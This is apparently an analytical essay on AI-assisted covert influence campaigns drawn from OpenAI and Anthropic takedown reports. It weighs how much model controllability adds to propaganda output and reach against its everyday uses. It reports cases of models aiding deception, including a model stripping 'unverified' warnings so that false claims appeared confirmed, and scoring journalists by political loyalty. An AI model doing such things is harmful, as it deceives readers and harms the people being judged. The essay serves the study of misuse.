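Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace, although the accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. At least four of the people worked for official NCRI media outlets. With the same playbook in their workspaces, people can contribute to one campaign without talking to each other or knowing who the others are. An ordinary propaganda office coordinates this work through meetings, training and an editor who knows the party line.

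The network's output used the MEK's slogan "Woman, Resistance, Freedom" instead of "Woman, Life, Freedom", the protest slogan that became famous in 2022. The famous version probably appears far more often in a model's training data, so a model that followed instructions less reliably would tend to revert to it. A find-and-replace command would fix that mistake, but not a paragraph that was too favorable to a rival opposition group, such as the monarchists the network was attacking.

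People in the network still checked at least some of the work, through an approval committee and a review process in which correctors reported to managers. With a weaker model, these reviewers would have had more to correct, and leaving the agent to work alone would have been riskier. Better control probably saved more coordination here than in any of the other cases, though Anthropic didn't measure how much.

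### Choosing which accounts act

For the 2025 service, how much a mistake mattered depended on the action. Suppose each of its 100 accounts saw 20 posts a day, so Claude made 2,000 decisions. If 5% went against the persona's politics, that would be 100 wrong actions a day. Most would be harmless, since hardly anyone notices a stray like and real people are inconsistent too. A comment praising the client's opponent would be worse, especially if the client saw it.

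A simple rule could have done some of this work, for example by liking any post that praised a client. But it would have worked badly on sarcastic posts, and it couldn't have written comments that fitted the conversation. The service could also have used a less reliable model for likes and had someone approve the comments, but it seems to have wanted a large set of accounts that needed little attention, and it would have lost part of that.

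The Malaysian election-manipulation platform used more conventional software for a similar purpose. An Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used Claude to help build a system that managed about a thousand fake X accounts and targeted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its dashboard let a user set how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the prime minister's account. Once a programmer has tested such a feature, it works the same way every time, even if the model that wrote it is unreliable. A less controllable model would have made the platform slower to build but not necessarily worse.

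### Translation and editing

Four people working for Russian state media used Claude for the kind of work a sub-editor does. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and social media posts into articles in Russian. A contractor turned material from Telegram into Latin American Spanish for Sputnik, and an employee of a state-owned outlet wrote captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live television. Anthropic says all of this went into newsrooms that already had professional editors.

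In one Russian state-media case, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the actor told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. Claude obeyed, so readers did not learn that those claims were unverified. But if Claude had kept the warnings, an editor could have deleted them in seconds. Control over Claude made the deception slightly more convenient, but its speed and range of languages did more to increase what one person could produce.

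Translation was also central to a Russian campaign that used ChatGPT to make short news videos about Africa. The actors pasted in a long Russian text, asked for a video script, had it translated into French and asked for a description with hashtags. For the most elaborate videos, they split the script into two-sentence pieces and asked for an image or video prompt for each. OpenAI noticed that one published French caption had a grammatical mistake that wasn't in ChatGPT's translation. It concluded that someone had transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it. A team without good French gains a great deal from a fluent translator.

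Some campaigns asked models to translate messages not meant for the public. Accounts probably based in China posed as journalists and consultants and had ChatGPT translate offers to pay $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy and to buy classified documents. OpenAI could not tell whether the accounts had sent the offers. In the campaign defending the alleged cult leader in Argentina, a Russian speaker translated work instructions for a colleague in Pakistan. A separate set of instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day.

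Editing takes more control than translation, because the model has to change one thing and leave the rest alone. In the campaign aimed at African readers, the ChatGPT user sometimes pasted in detailed feedback in Russian, apparently from a manager, and had the model revise an article accordingly. A less controllable model might have needed two or three attempts, but someone was already reading the drafts closely enough to comment on them and would have noticed the mistakes.

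Poor fluency can do more damage. A Russian campaign built around a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, published an article that called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light". OpenAI took this as a sign of machine translation from a Slavic language. The article didn't come from ChatGPT, and a modern language model would probably have got the phrase right, even if it couldn't reliably write to a word limit.

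### Plans, staff reviews and code

The three Iranian accounts belonged to people working in or for state propaganda institutions, who used Claude largely to plan and organise. One worked at the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which runs a network of cultural attachés abroad. This person produced officially branded documents containing a nine-part influence plan and detailed arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. They wrote that the attachés should be the "director" of a story and not its narrator, so that the messages would seem to come from independent voices.

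The second account served the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, which ran what it called a cognitive warfare command room from a seminary in Mashhad. Its project "Manjanegh" ("Catapult") employed dozens of activists to repackage the security services' public reports under personas with no visible connection to the services. Paid promotion then spread the repackaged material through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

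Anthropic linked the third account to a director at the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization. This actor wrote messages in the official voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesperson. During the 2026 war between Iran, the United States and Israel, the campaign also attributed false claims to Western research institutes, including RAND and Brookings.

Across the three operations, Claude helped write manuals, databases of targets, systems for managing personas, and content in six languages. Anthropic thought that so much material would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. That may be a large gain, but most of it seems to come from the model's capability rather than from ease of control. If the model leaves a section out of a planning document, the user can ask for it. Writing in the spokesperson's voice needed more control, although official statements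 are formulaic enough for most fluent models to imitate. An unreliable model would have done the most damage to the multilingual posts, because the staff may not have been able to check all six languages.

The Russian-speaking actor in the Central African Republic used Claude to manage staff. Besides scripts for a radio station, Claude wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal process and criteria for scoring articles by staff. The actor then had Claude apply the criteria and recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the actor renamed it in neutral terms and continued. A less controllable model would have scored the articles less consistently, which would have been worse for the staff, but someone who wanted an excuse to dismiss disloyal journalists could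 probably still have used the scores.

OpenAI's reports repeatedly describe campaigns using ChatGPT for internal paperwork. The man linked to Chinese law enforcement mainly used ChatGPT to polish his status reports, and OpenAI found no sign that its models had written the related posts it saw online. The campaign that smeared Mahrang Baloch asked for a performance review of its own work, with timelines and account-maintenance tasks. The main Rybar-linked account used ChatGPT to translate a list of services for clients and edit a proposal for an election-interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project in its plans had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

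In October 2026, OpenAI again described internal reporting in both campaigns it had disrupted, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian staff used ChatGPT to update their bosses (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). Takedown reports may over-represent this kind of work, because investigators learn far more about a campaign from a status report than from a tweet.

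Some office tasks do require a model to follow instructions exactly. The data-centre campaign had ChatGPT extract usernames, remove hyperlinks, put links at the start of text and arrange data for spreadsheets. A mistake in one line could send a comment to the wrong place. However, ordinary scripts have done this work for decades, and the campaign also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins. Once the code works, staff no longer need the model to follow instructions correctly each time.

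Research requests needed even less control. One campaign from China asked ChatGPT to find niche blogs and forums and to list common Tibetan names. OpenAI compared the results to those of a search engine and judged that the model had made the work more convenient without necessarily giving the campaign a new ability.

The International Burke Institute, the supposed think tank with the "Svetofor coalition", relied on AI even less for its main product. OpenAI found that ChatGPT had written posts promoting the institute's website, replies to other people's posts, and summaries of Telegram channels, and had drawn logos for a dozen of those channels. The website claimed to have world-famous experts and offered an index rating countries' sovereignty. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, including one on migration credited to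 a food scientist in Australia.

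## How far AI-assisted campaigns reached

OpenAI rated the Burke Institute campaign at the lower end of Category Three. It reported in August 2026 that the campaign's posts typically drew few views and its official accounts had few subscribers, although its Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

The table compares that result with other campaigns from OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 takedown reports. The ratings for the two campaigns OpenAI described in October come from press coverage. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, gives a Five for the Russian campaign in Latin America and a Four for an Iranian one. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives the same ratings, plus a separate Two for the Iranian campaign's comments.

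| Campaign | Rating | What carried it | Rated by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political tweets in Kenya | One | X accounts | Anthropic |
| "Tech and Tariffs", probably from China | One | Fake X accounts | OpenAI |
| Data-centre comments, probably from China | No separate rating | Fake X accounts | OpenAI |
| LKM's fake news network | Two | About 70 websites and over 300 X accounts | Anthropic |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Two | Telegram | Anthropic |
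| Iranian campaign, comments | Two | Social media accounts | OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny |
| Invented news in Bangladesh | Three | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Anthropic |
| Burke Institute | Low Three | Telegram channels and social media posts | OpenAI |
| "Fish Food", linked to Rybar | High Three | Established X and Telegram accounts | OpenAI |
| "Trolling Stone", defending an alleged cult leader | Low Four | Regional news sites in Argentina | OpenAI |
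| "No Bell", aimed at African readers | Low Four | African news sites | OpenAI |
| Iranian campaign, articles | Four | About a dozen online outlets | OpenAI, according to Johnson |
| "Dark Clark", Russian, in Latin America | Five | News coverage, TikTok and fake audio clips | OpenAI, according to Johnson |

Publishing more did not lead to a higher rating. LKM published 8,913 articles and received a Two, while the Iranian campaign placed about 100 and received a Four. However, LKM wrote for search engines, and people who find an article through a search leave no public trace comparable to a like or a share, so the rating may miss part of LKM's audience.

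Bot Mutiny reports that, across the 30 covert campaigns OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, the company found that those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is plausible, but it partly follows from how the Breakout Scale works, since a campaign normally needs mainstream media to amplify it before it can be rated Four. Counting readers would be a fairer test, but hardly any of these cases include a reader count.

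OpenAI's ratings in the table are also higher than usual. Johnson writes that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above a One or a Two, but six of the eight OpenAI ratings here do. Campaigns may have become better at finding an audience, or OpenAI may have become more selective about which cases to publish.

### Six tweets from one prompt

The Rybar-linked campaign provides an accidental experiment on what draws views. A ChatGPT user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827 followers.

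OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets. As a rough check, compare the two extremes: the larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. The larger account got roughly 25 views per 100 followers, and the smaller one got 7. At the larger account's rate, the smaller account's tweet would still have had only about 200 views.

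The number of followers accounts for most of the gap. The remaining difference, which is less than fourfold, could come from the wording, the time of day, X's recommendation system or luck.

All six tweets came from the same prompt, so they were probably similar in quality, and comparing them can't show that quality is unimportant. The batch included no tweets written by people, so it also can't show whether AI-written tweets do better or worse than human ones. And nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random. If someone saved the best tweet for the biggest account, its text would explain some of the reach that seems to come from the account's followers.

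A better experiment would take tweets written by a person, a highly controllable model and a less controllable one, and assign them at random to large and small accounts. With hundreds of tweets, researchers could measure the effect of the text separately from that of the account. An actor with a large network could easily run this test, but a researcher could not run it without deceiving the public.

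Even this small batch suggests that better control of a model doesn't guarantee reach. The same model followed the same instruction for all six tweets, yet one got only 57 views. The model also didn't supply the 600,000 followers. Rybar has spent years building an audience, and many of the accounts that posted the campaign's texts had tens of thousands of followers. OpenAI still saw no mainstream news outlet amplify the campaign, which kept it in Category Three.

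### Articles in real news outlets

"No Bell" did poorly on social media. One of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers when Meta removed it, and three newer ones had almost none. Its long articles did better, because African news websites published them. Many were credited to Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a political scientist with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name, including at least one in South Africa's *Sunday Independent*, but no credible evidence that he existed. A photograph published as his also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

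The actor sometimes tried to control ChatGPT's style by telling it to write like a human journalist and to avoid em-dashes, which many readers associate with AI. When this failed, it didn't necessarily prevent publication. A Ghanaian news site published one article that was garbled because someone had removed the dashes from ChatGPT's text. A model that reliably left out the dashes would have produced a cleaner article, but the site's editors evidently didn't require one.

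"Trolling Stone" had a similar split between social media and news sites. In October 2025 its staff set up six Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. The pages typically gained a few hundred followers each. Most of the campaign's comments appeared under articles it had also produced, so much of the apparent debate involved only the campaign itself. The main exception was a set of comments attacking Rolling Stone Argentina for its reporting on the alleged cult leader, which appeared under the magazine's posts about music.

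Those comments could cite the campaign's news articles. A Russian-speaking user edited one article with ChatGPT on 26 October, and it appeared the next day under what looked like a Spanish-speaking journalist's name. Facebook comments then linked to it as a refutation of Rolling Stone. OpenAI couldn't confirm how the campaign got its articles onto regional news sites. Editors may have chosen them on merit, accepted payment or published them without much checking.

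The Iranian campaign is a closer comparison because one actor used ChatGPT for both articles and comments. The campaign invented seven journalists, improved long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and drafted emails offering the articles to editors. Antoniuk reports that the earliest article OpenAI found dated from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook. Batches of comments in English and Persian got few likes, views or replies.

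The articles therefore reached places that the comments did not, though the same model helped with both. Still, most of an outlet's followers will never see a particular article, and Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Some placements may also have been easy to get. According to Bot Mutiny, one of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political website, where staff don't review posts before publication.

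A hundred articles in about fifteen months is six or seven a month, which one full-time writer could produce without AI. The campaign more likely struggled to write English that editors would accept. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. If he is right, using the model brought the campaign more readers as well as saving time. But the gain came mainly from the model's fluency, since a person could easily check six or seven articles a month for mistakes in following instructions.

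### Dark Clark and the Burke Institute

The Russian campaign known as "Dark Clark" is reportedly the first that OpenAI has rated a Five. It is named after Mia Clark, an invented woman who appeared to run the Social Research Center in Latin America. The centre's local employees didn't know they were working for Russians. OpenAI concluded that the staff in Russia controlled the centre because they discussed pay, hiring and firing in reports they prepared with ChatGPT.

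AI seems to have written little of the campaign's public material, so the rating may not show what AI can now do for propaganda. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI found that the actors used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, and in most cases didn't see them using it to create content for the campaign. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the centre produced more than 60 articles, many of them containing original research by its employees.

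Antoniuk reports that the actors used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of these circulated online. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the campaign released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. Johnson, who describes the recording, doesn't say which AI tool the actors used to make it. Even if ChatGPT wrote the script, staff could read and correct such a short text, so precise control of the model would have added little. The rumour also spread when people in La Paz had good reason to worry about what the government might do next.

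The campaign's most elaborate success was in Peru. The actors claimed that in May 2026 they posed as Lima's regional education authority and emailed schools with instructions to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. According to the actors, some schools complied and sent back photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

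OpenAI confirmed that the stories existed, but the account of how the schools responded comes from the actors. A politician's reaction fits Category Five, which covers amplification by high-profile people. Schools holding events because of a fake email sounds more like Category Six, which includes concrete action. OpenAI may have chosen Five because it could verify the press coverage but not the events. The deception depended on a false sender and on old tensions between Poles and Ukrainians, and any competent writer of Spanish could have written such an email.

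Official denials and fact-checks are better evidence of reach than a campaign's own statistics, because they come from people with no reason to exaggerate it. Lupa Media, for example, examined a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit its citizens to fight for Ukraine. But a denial shows only that officials noticed a claim and thought it worth answering, not how many people believed it. The denial may also introduce the claim to people who had never heard it.

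The Burke Institute also had little AI-written material on its website, but it copied most of its articles, while the Social Research Center paid people to do new research. Besides promoting the site, one of the Burke campaign's staff used ChatGPT to write German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck") that criticised Ukraine and the German government.

The quality of the research may not explain the difference between a Three and a Five. The evidence for the Five comes mostly from fake recordings, false emails and the resulting news coverage, and the centre's articles may have contributed very little. The two cases show more clearly that AI's share of the text is a poor guide to reach. OpenAI said that the two October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

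### Actors that already had an audience

The Breakout Scale fits poorly for actors who already have an audience. The Russian-speaking actor in the Central African Republic had Claude write scripts for the radio station Radio Lengo Songo. Anything the station broadcast reached its listeners directly, without having to spread between online communities.

Claude could make the scripts cheaper or better, but the station already had its transmitter and its listeners. If staff would otherwise have written the same number of scripts by hand, the audience would have been about the same size. AI would have increased the audience only if it led the station to broadcast for longer, use another language or become more popular. Anthropic's records of what the actor asked for can't show whether any of this happened, because Anthropic can't follow an operation after its material is released.

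The wider Russian effort in the region doesn't rely on AI for distribution either. Lautman describes leaked documents about Politology, a network that grew out of Wagner founder Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence business. An investigation of those documents found that more than 60 Russians recruited journalists, paid local media to publish stories and worked with political figures across Africa and Latin America. In July 2026, researchers who track Wagner also found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions linked to a man coordinating Politology's work in the Central African Republic.

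The four people who worked for Russian state media are a similar case. Captions and voiceover scripts for live television reach whoever is already watching the channel, and the programme would have gone ahead without Claude. The journalist who translated Telegram posts into Latin American Spanish for Sputnik may have gained more readers, because some of those stories might otherwise never have appeared in Spanish, but Claude only supplied the translation and the readers came through Sputnik. Anthropic's comparison with the output of a whole editorial team measures how much these people could produce, not how many people read it.

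### A propaganda site before and after AI

The takedown reports rarely show how a campaign performed before it began using AI. The study by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues in *PNAS Nexus* does, and its evidence doesn't come from a company that sells a language model. The Russian-linked site they studied published far more after adopting AI, and its articles remained about as persuasive in a survey experiment.

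The researchers, who include Linvill, also found that the site covered a broader range of subjects after the change. Publishing that much more without becoming less persuasive is a real advantage for a propagandist, who might have expected the quality to fall. It is also clear evidence that AI increased the site's output, since the comparison is with the same site before the change.

The study is weaker as evidence about reach. Researchers showed participants the articles, so the experiment couldn't measure whether more people visited the site. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out the effects of other changes around the same time, such as more staff, more money or a busier period in the war. A similar site that didn't adopt AI would have been a useful control.

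It also can't show how much of the increase came from controllability, because adopting AI changed the site's fluency, speed and cost at once. If the increase depended mainly on having a cheap model that could rewrite news articles, a less controllable model might have produced most of it.

### Labour saved and audience gained

AI's effect on labour is much easier to find in these cases than its effect on audiences. Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI helps campaigns produce more and translate better but doesn't solve the main problem of distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). The same month, OpenAI said that the campaigns it had disrupted hadn't gained a significantly larger audience through its services.

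OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but others have seen the same thing. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* describes campaigns that rely mainly on mass-produced, low-quality AI content and get minimal engagement, judging by publicly visible figures. This finding applies only to some campaigns, and the researchers also saw large differences in quality and sophistication.

The six Rybar tweets show how far apart the two kinds of uplift can be. Writing a tweet by hand costs 36 cents at the midpoint of Musser's estimates, so a model can save at most that much per tweet. It saved about the same amount on the tweet with 57 views as on the one with more than 150,000.

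Savings can turn into reach if the campaign spends them on distribution. Suppose a campaign runs 100 fake accounts that each post 20 times a day, the quota in the instructions for "Trolling Stone". Musser's midpoints give these yearly costs:

| How the campaign produces posts | Cost per year |
| --- | --- |
| People write them | $262,800 |
| People check drafts, 60% usable | $87,600 |
| People check drafts, 95% usable | $51,100 |
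| The model writes and nobody checks | about $7,300 |

Adopting a mediocre model frees about $175,000 a year, which could pay for a lot of advertisements or placed articles. Making that model much more reliable frees another $36,500, about 6% of the $600,000 annual budget in the most ambitious plan that the Rybar-linked account worked on. If the model became so reliable that the campaign stopped checking its posts, the extra saving would be about $80,000, or 13% of that budget.

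These figures probably overstate how much controllability contributed, because some of the unusable drafts would have failed for other reasons, such as bad grammar. They are also based on the assumption that a campaign can move money from writers to advertising. A state agency with a fixed number of staff may give its writers other work, and a small commercial firm may keep the savings as profit instead of spending them on reach.

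Fluent writing can increase an audience more directly, as it may have when editors accepted the Iranian articles. Better control might also increase the audience of a campaign that relies on live conversations, such as the impersonation of the Iranian activist, though the Breakout Scale wouldn't show it. In most of the other cases, the followers, editors and broadcasters who brought the audience would have been there even without a model that was easier to control.

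### Early removal and inflated claims

Some campaigns get low ratings partly because platforms remove their accounts early. Three of the Facebook pages in "No Bell" were new when Meta banned them, so their tiny followings are weak evidence of what they would have achieved in a year. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi also lost accounts early, according to its operator. X had suspended some accounts connected to "Tech and Tariffs" before OpenAI published its findings.

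If early removal explained most of the low reach, the campaigns that lasted longest should have done best. The Iranian campaign partly fits this. It published articles for more than a year and received a rating of Four, but its articles often drew little reaction. The Rybar network had a large audience long before OpenAI banned the accounts that wrote for it, so its popularity can't be credited to ChatGPT. There are too few cases with known dates to estimate how much further the other campaigns would have spread if they had not been removed early.

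The actors' own claims, by contrast, tend to exaggerate their influence. The "Dark Clark" reports went to an unknown superior, and OpenAI warned that the actors took credit in them for events they had nothing to do with. Lautman describes two claims that are hard to judge. The actors said they were behind anti-government graffiti in Buenos Aires and an invented story that President Javier Milei had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Researchers had previously linked both to Politology. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the actors were taking credit for Politology's work or belonged to the same organisation.

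Staff whose jobs depend on a superior's approval have a reason to exaggerate their results, and ChatGPT makes it easier to write an impressive report. A model that follows instructions well will produce the requested tone, headings and success stories whether or not the successes are real. This helps the staff, but it could leave their superiors worse informed and lead them to fund campaigns that don't work.

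So the most dependable evidence of reach comes from outside the conversation with the model. OpenAI could match the actors' claims about Peru with published news stories, and fact-checkers and officials in Latin America had responded publicly to some of the fakes. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the Rybar-linked account's plans for agents and large events. Those plans may have been a sales pitch that no client accepted.

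### Foreign campaigns before the American midterms

Several of the 2026 campaigns addressed Americans in the months before the November midterm elections. The two Chinese campaigns dealt with electricity prices, data centres and tariffs. OpenAI found little authentic engagement with either and no evidence that their messages had spread beyond the campaigns' own activity. The Iranian writers concentrated on the war and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), published more after it began.

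None of this is evidence that AI helped a foreign government change a midterm result, nor is it good evidence that AI didn't. OpenAI published its findings on the Chinese campaigns in June and on the Iranian one on 8 October, almost four weeks before election day, so neither report could cover the final weeks, when there is the least time to correct a false story. A covert campaign aimed at one close district could also affect the result there while scoring very low on a scale that measures how widely a message spreads.

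## What else controllable models are used for

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT by August 2026. If controllability mainly helped influence operations, measured by use, covert political work would have to outweigh nearly everything else those people ask for. The large usage studies make that very hard to believe, although they record what people ask for and not how closely the model had to follow instructions.

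### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude to do

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. A language model sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic and purpose. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them, and the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. Editing text that the user supplied accounted for 10.6% of messages and translation for 4.5%. Influence campaigns use models for both tasks, as do students and people writing to a foreign landlord.

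OpenAI has continued this work in a dataset called Signals. The October 2026 version covers a million messages a month, sent by adults between July 2024 and September 2026. Rijo (2026) went through all 24 of the dataset's spreadsheets in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. The last column of this table is inferred, because OpenAI doesn't measure it.

| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 | Does the model have to follow instructions closely? (inference) |
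| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring | 26.1% | 28.1% | Rarely, since many different answers would do |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | Often, for length, tone and format |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% | Usually, since code that misses one requirement may not run |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% | Often, but the user can see a mistake at once |

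Looking things up accounts for about another fifth, roughly the same share as writing according to Southern (2026) in *ChatGPT Data*. The share of work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2%.

These figures leave out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and people who deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their conversations. Business and Codex use includes much of the work in which control matters most. The people left out may include some threat actors, who have a reason to hide their conversations.

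In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. In its chat and office products, 17% of conversations ended in an explanation, 15% in a document or report and 11% in guidance. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Around 80% of conversations that produced marketing copy, blog posts or articles were for work, while most creative writing was personal, including a lot of fan fiction and poetry.

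Neither company's published categories separate covert political writing from other writing, so an article for one of LKM's fake news sites would probably count as an ordinary blog post or article written for work. Even a separate category might not show a rare use. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, notes that OpenAI adds random noise to the figures for privacy and withholds any cell with 100 or fewer weighted requests. In a sample of a million messages, that cutoff could hide any use rarer than one message in 10,000.

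### Which of these uses need control

Chatterji and colleagues' split between asking, doing and expressing comes closest to measuring this. "Doing" means the user wants the model to produce something or carry out a task. Search Engine Journal gives the shares as 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. OpenAI later found that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside work.

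Whether a request counts as "doing" is only a rough measure of how much control the user needs. A request for a birthday poem counts as doing, though almost any cheerful poem would satisfy it. Someone with a question about a drug dose might badly need the model to stick to the patient's weight and age, but the question counts as "asking".

People also need a far more controllable model when they give it one instruction and leave it to work than when they correct it as they go. The median Claude chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, an agent that works with much less supervision, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the difference in autonomy between the products to people delegating more of the same tasks.

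The usage studies themselves rely on controllable models. OpenAI builds Signals by having a model read a million messages a month and classify each one using a fixed list of 23 labels. If the model ignored the list 1% of the time, OpenAI would have 10,000 unusable answers every month. Companies sort complaints, invoices and support tickets in much the same way, but no public dataset shows what share of all model use depends on this kind of reliability.

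### The campaigns found so far

OpenAI's count of over 40 disrupted networks up to October 2025 covers misuse of all kinds. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence campaigns by October 2026.

Both numbers are minimums, because OpenAI can count only the networks it has found and includes only those it has reported. Anthropic's analysis of hacking similarly left out known cases. It covered 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity in a year, which Anthropic said were only the subset of its bans with enough detail for a thorough assessment.

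The pace of discovery also suggests that many campaigns are missing from the published cases. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reported more than 20 operations and networks in roughly the first nine months of that year, and the total a year later was just over 40. ChatGPT's message volume grew almost sixfold in the year to June 2025. If misuse had grown at anything like that rate, and OpenAI had caught a constant share of it, the count should have risen much faster. The number of published cases may depend more on how many investigations a small team can finish than on how many campaigns exist.

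Adding up different companies' counts wouldn't solve this, because if a campaign uses several models, two companies could both count it while a third misses the part done with its model.

Influence campaigns would make up a tiny share of ChatGPT use even if OpenAI had missed most of them. Suppose 1,000 campaigns, over 30 times as many as OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, each sent ChatGPT 1,000 prompts a day, for a total of a million. Users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so the campaigns would account for one in 2,500 messages, or one in 1,000 "doing" messages.

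One prompt can also produce many posts. The Kenyan actor, for example, requested tweets in batches of fifty. If every campaign prompt produced fifty posts, the campaigns would get 50 million posts a day, equal to only 2% of the number of daily messages. Influence operations are therefore far from the main use of ChatGPT. No comparable figures exist for models that people run on their own computers.

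### Small shares and large harms

If one message in 2,500 belongs to a campaign, easier control could still do more harm than good, but only if the average campaign message does more than 2,499 times as much extra harm as the average other message does good.

If better control saved one second on each ordinary message, and people's time is worth $12 an hour, the savings over 2.5 billion messages a day would be roughly $3 billion a year. An influence campaign that tipped a national election could plausibly do more damage than that, but no published case comes close to showing that a campaign did so because its model was easier to control.

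An average can also hide a few terrible cases. Most campaigns might do almost nothing while one leads to someone's arrest or death. The false activist's contacts inside Iran, for example, could be in danger if exposed. An arrest would never show up in usage data, and someone could reasonably think it outweighs the time saved on millions of emails.

The other messages aren't all beneficial either. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm: influence operations, surveillance, fraud, hacking, weapons development, biological misuse and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs). Scammers need a model that stays in character, and police states need one that fills in the same form about thousands of people. So even if controllability did more harm than good overall, influence operations might not be the main reason. Nobody has published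 an estimate of how the harm divides between these uses.

### Using the same control against manipulation

Models that follow instructions help investigators with the repetitive tasks that make up much of their work, such as sorting thousands of posts by topic, matching texts to accounts and translating material from languages they can't read. OpenAI said in May 2024 that its own AI tools had cut investigations from weeks or months to days. In August 2026, it again described building tools to detect and expose covert campaigns. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of investigations with and without these tools, so the size of the gain is known only from its own statements.

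Ordinary users can also ask a model whether something is a trick. *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports OpenAI's finding that ChatGPT helps identify more scams than it helps carry out. There is no equivalent figure for propaganda, which is harder to ask about. People may suspect fraud when they receive a strange message about a parcel, but they have no reason to check an angry comment about electricity bills.

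The best experimental evidence of a defensive use comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory to describe it and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop had not shrunk two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

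This took a fair amount of control, because the model had to address each person's own reasons, argue only one side and stay polite to someone who might believe that the government had staged a terrorist attack. In later work, the same group found that the effect largely disappeared when the model couldn't use facts and evidence. In another experiment, the conversations still worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

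However, the same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In a 2026 paper, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about it. A version of the model without its safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version had similar effects. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories, and a second, corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

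That instruction to be accurate helps only if the person writing the prompt chooses to include it, as a public-health agency could but an influence campaign would not. Defenders also have to get people to take part. Costello's participants had joined a study, but someone who firmly believes a conspiracy theory may never open a chatbot to have their mind changed. A campaign can put its message under a post that person was going to read anyway. No field trial has shown that corrective chatbots can reach people on the scale of such a campaign.

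### Who gains most from a more obedient model?

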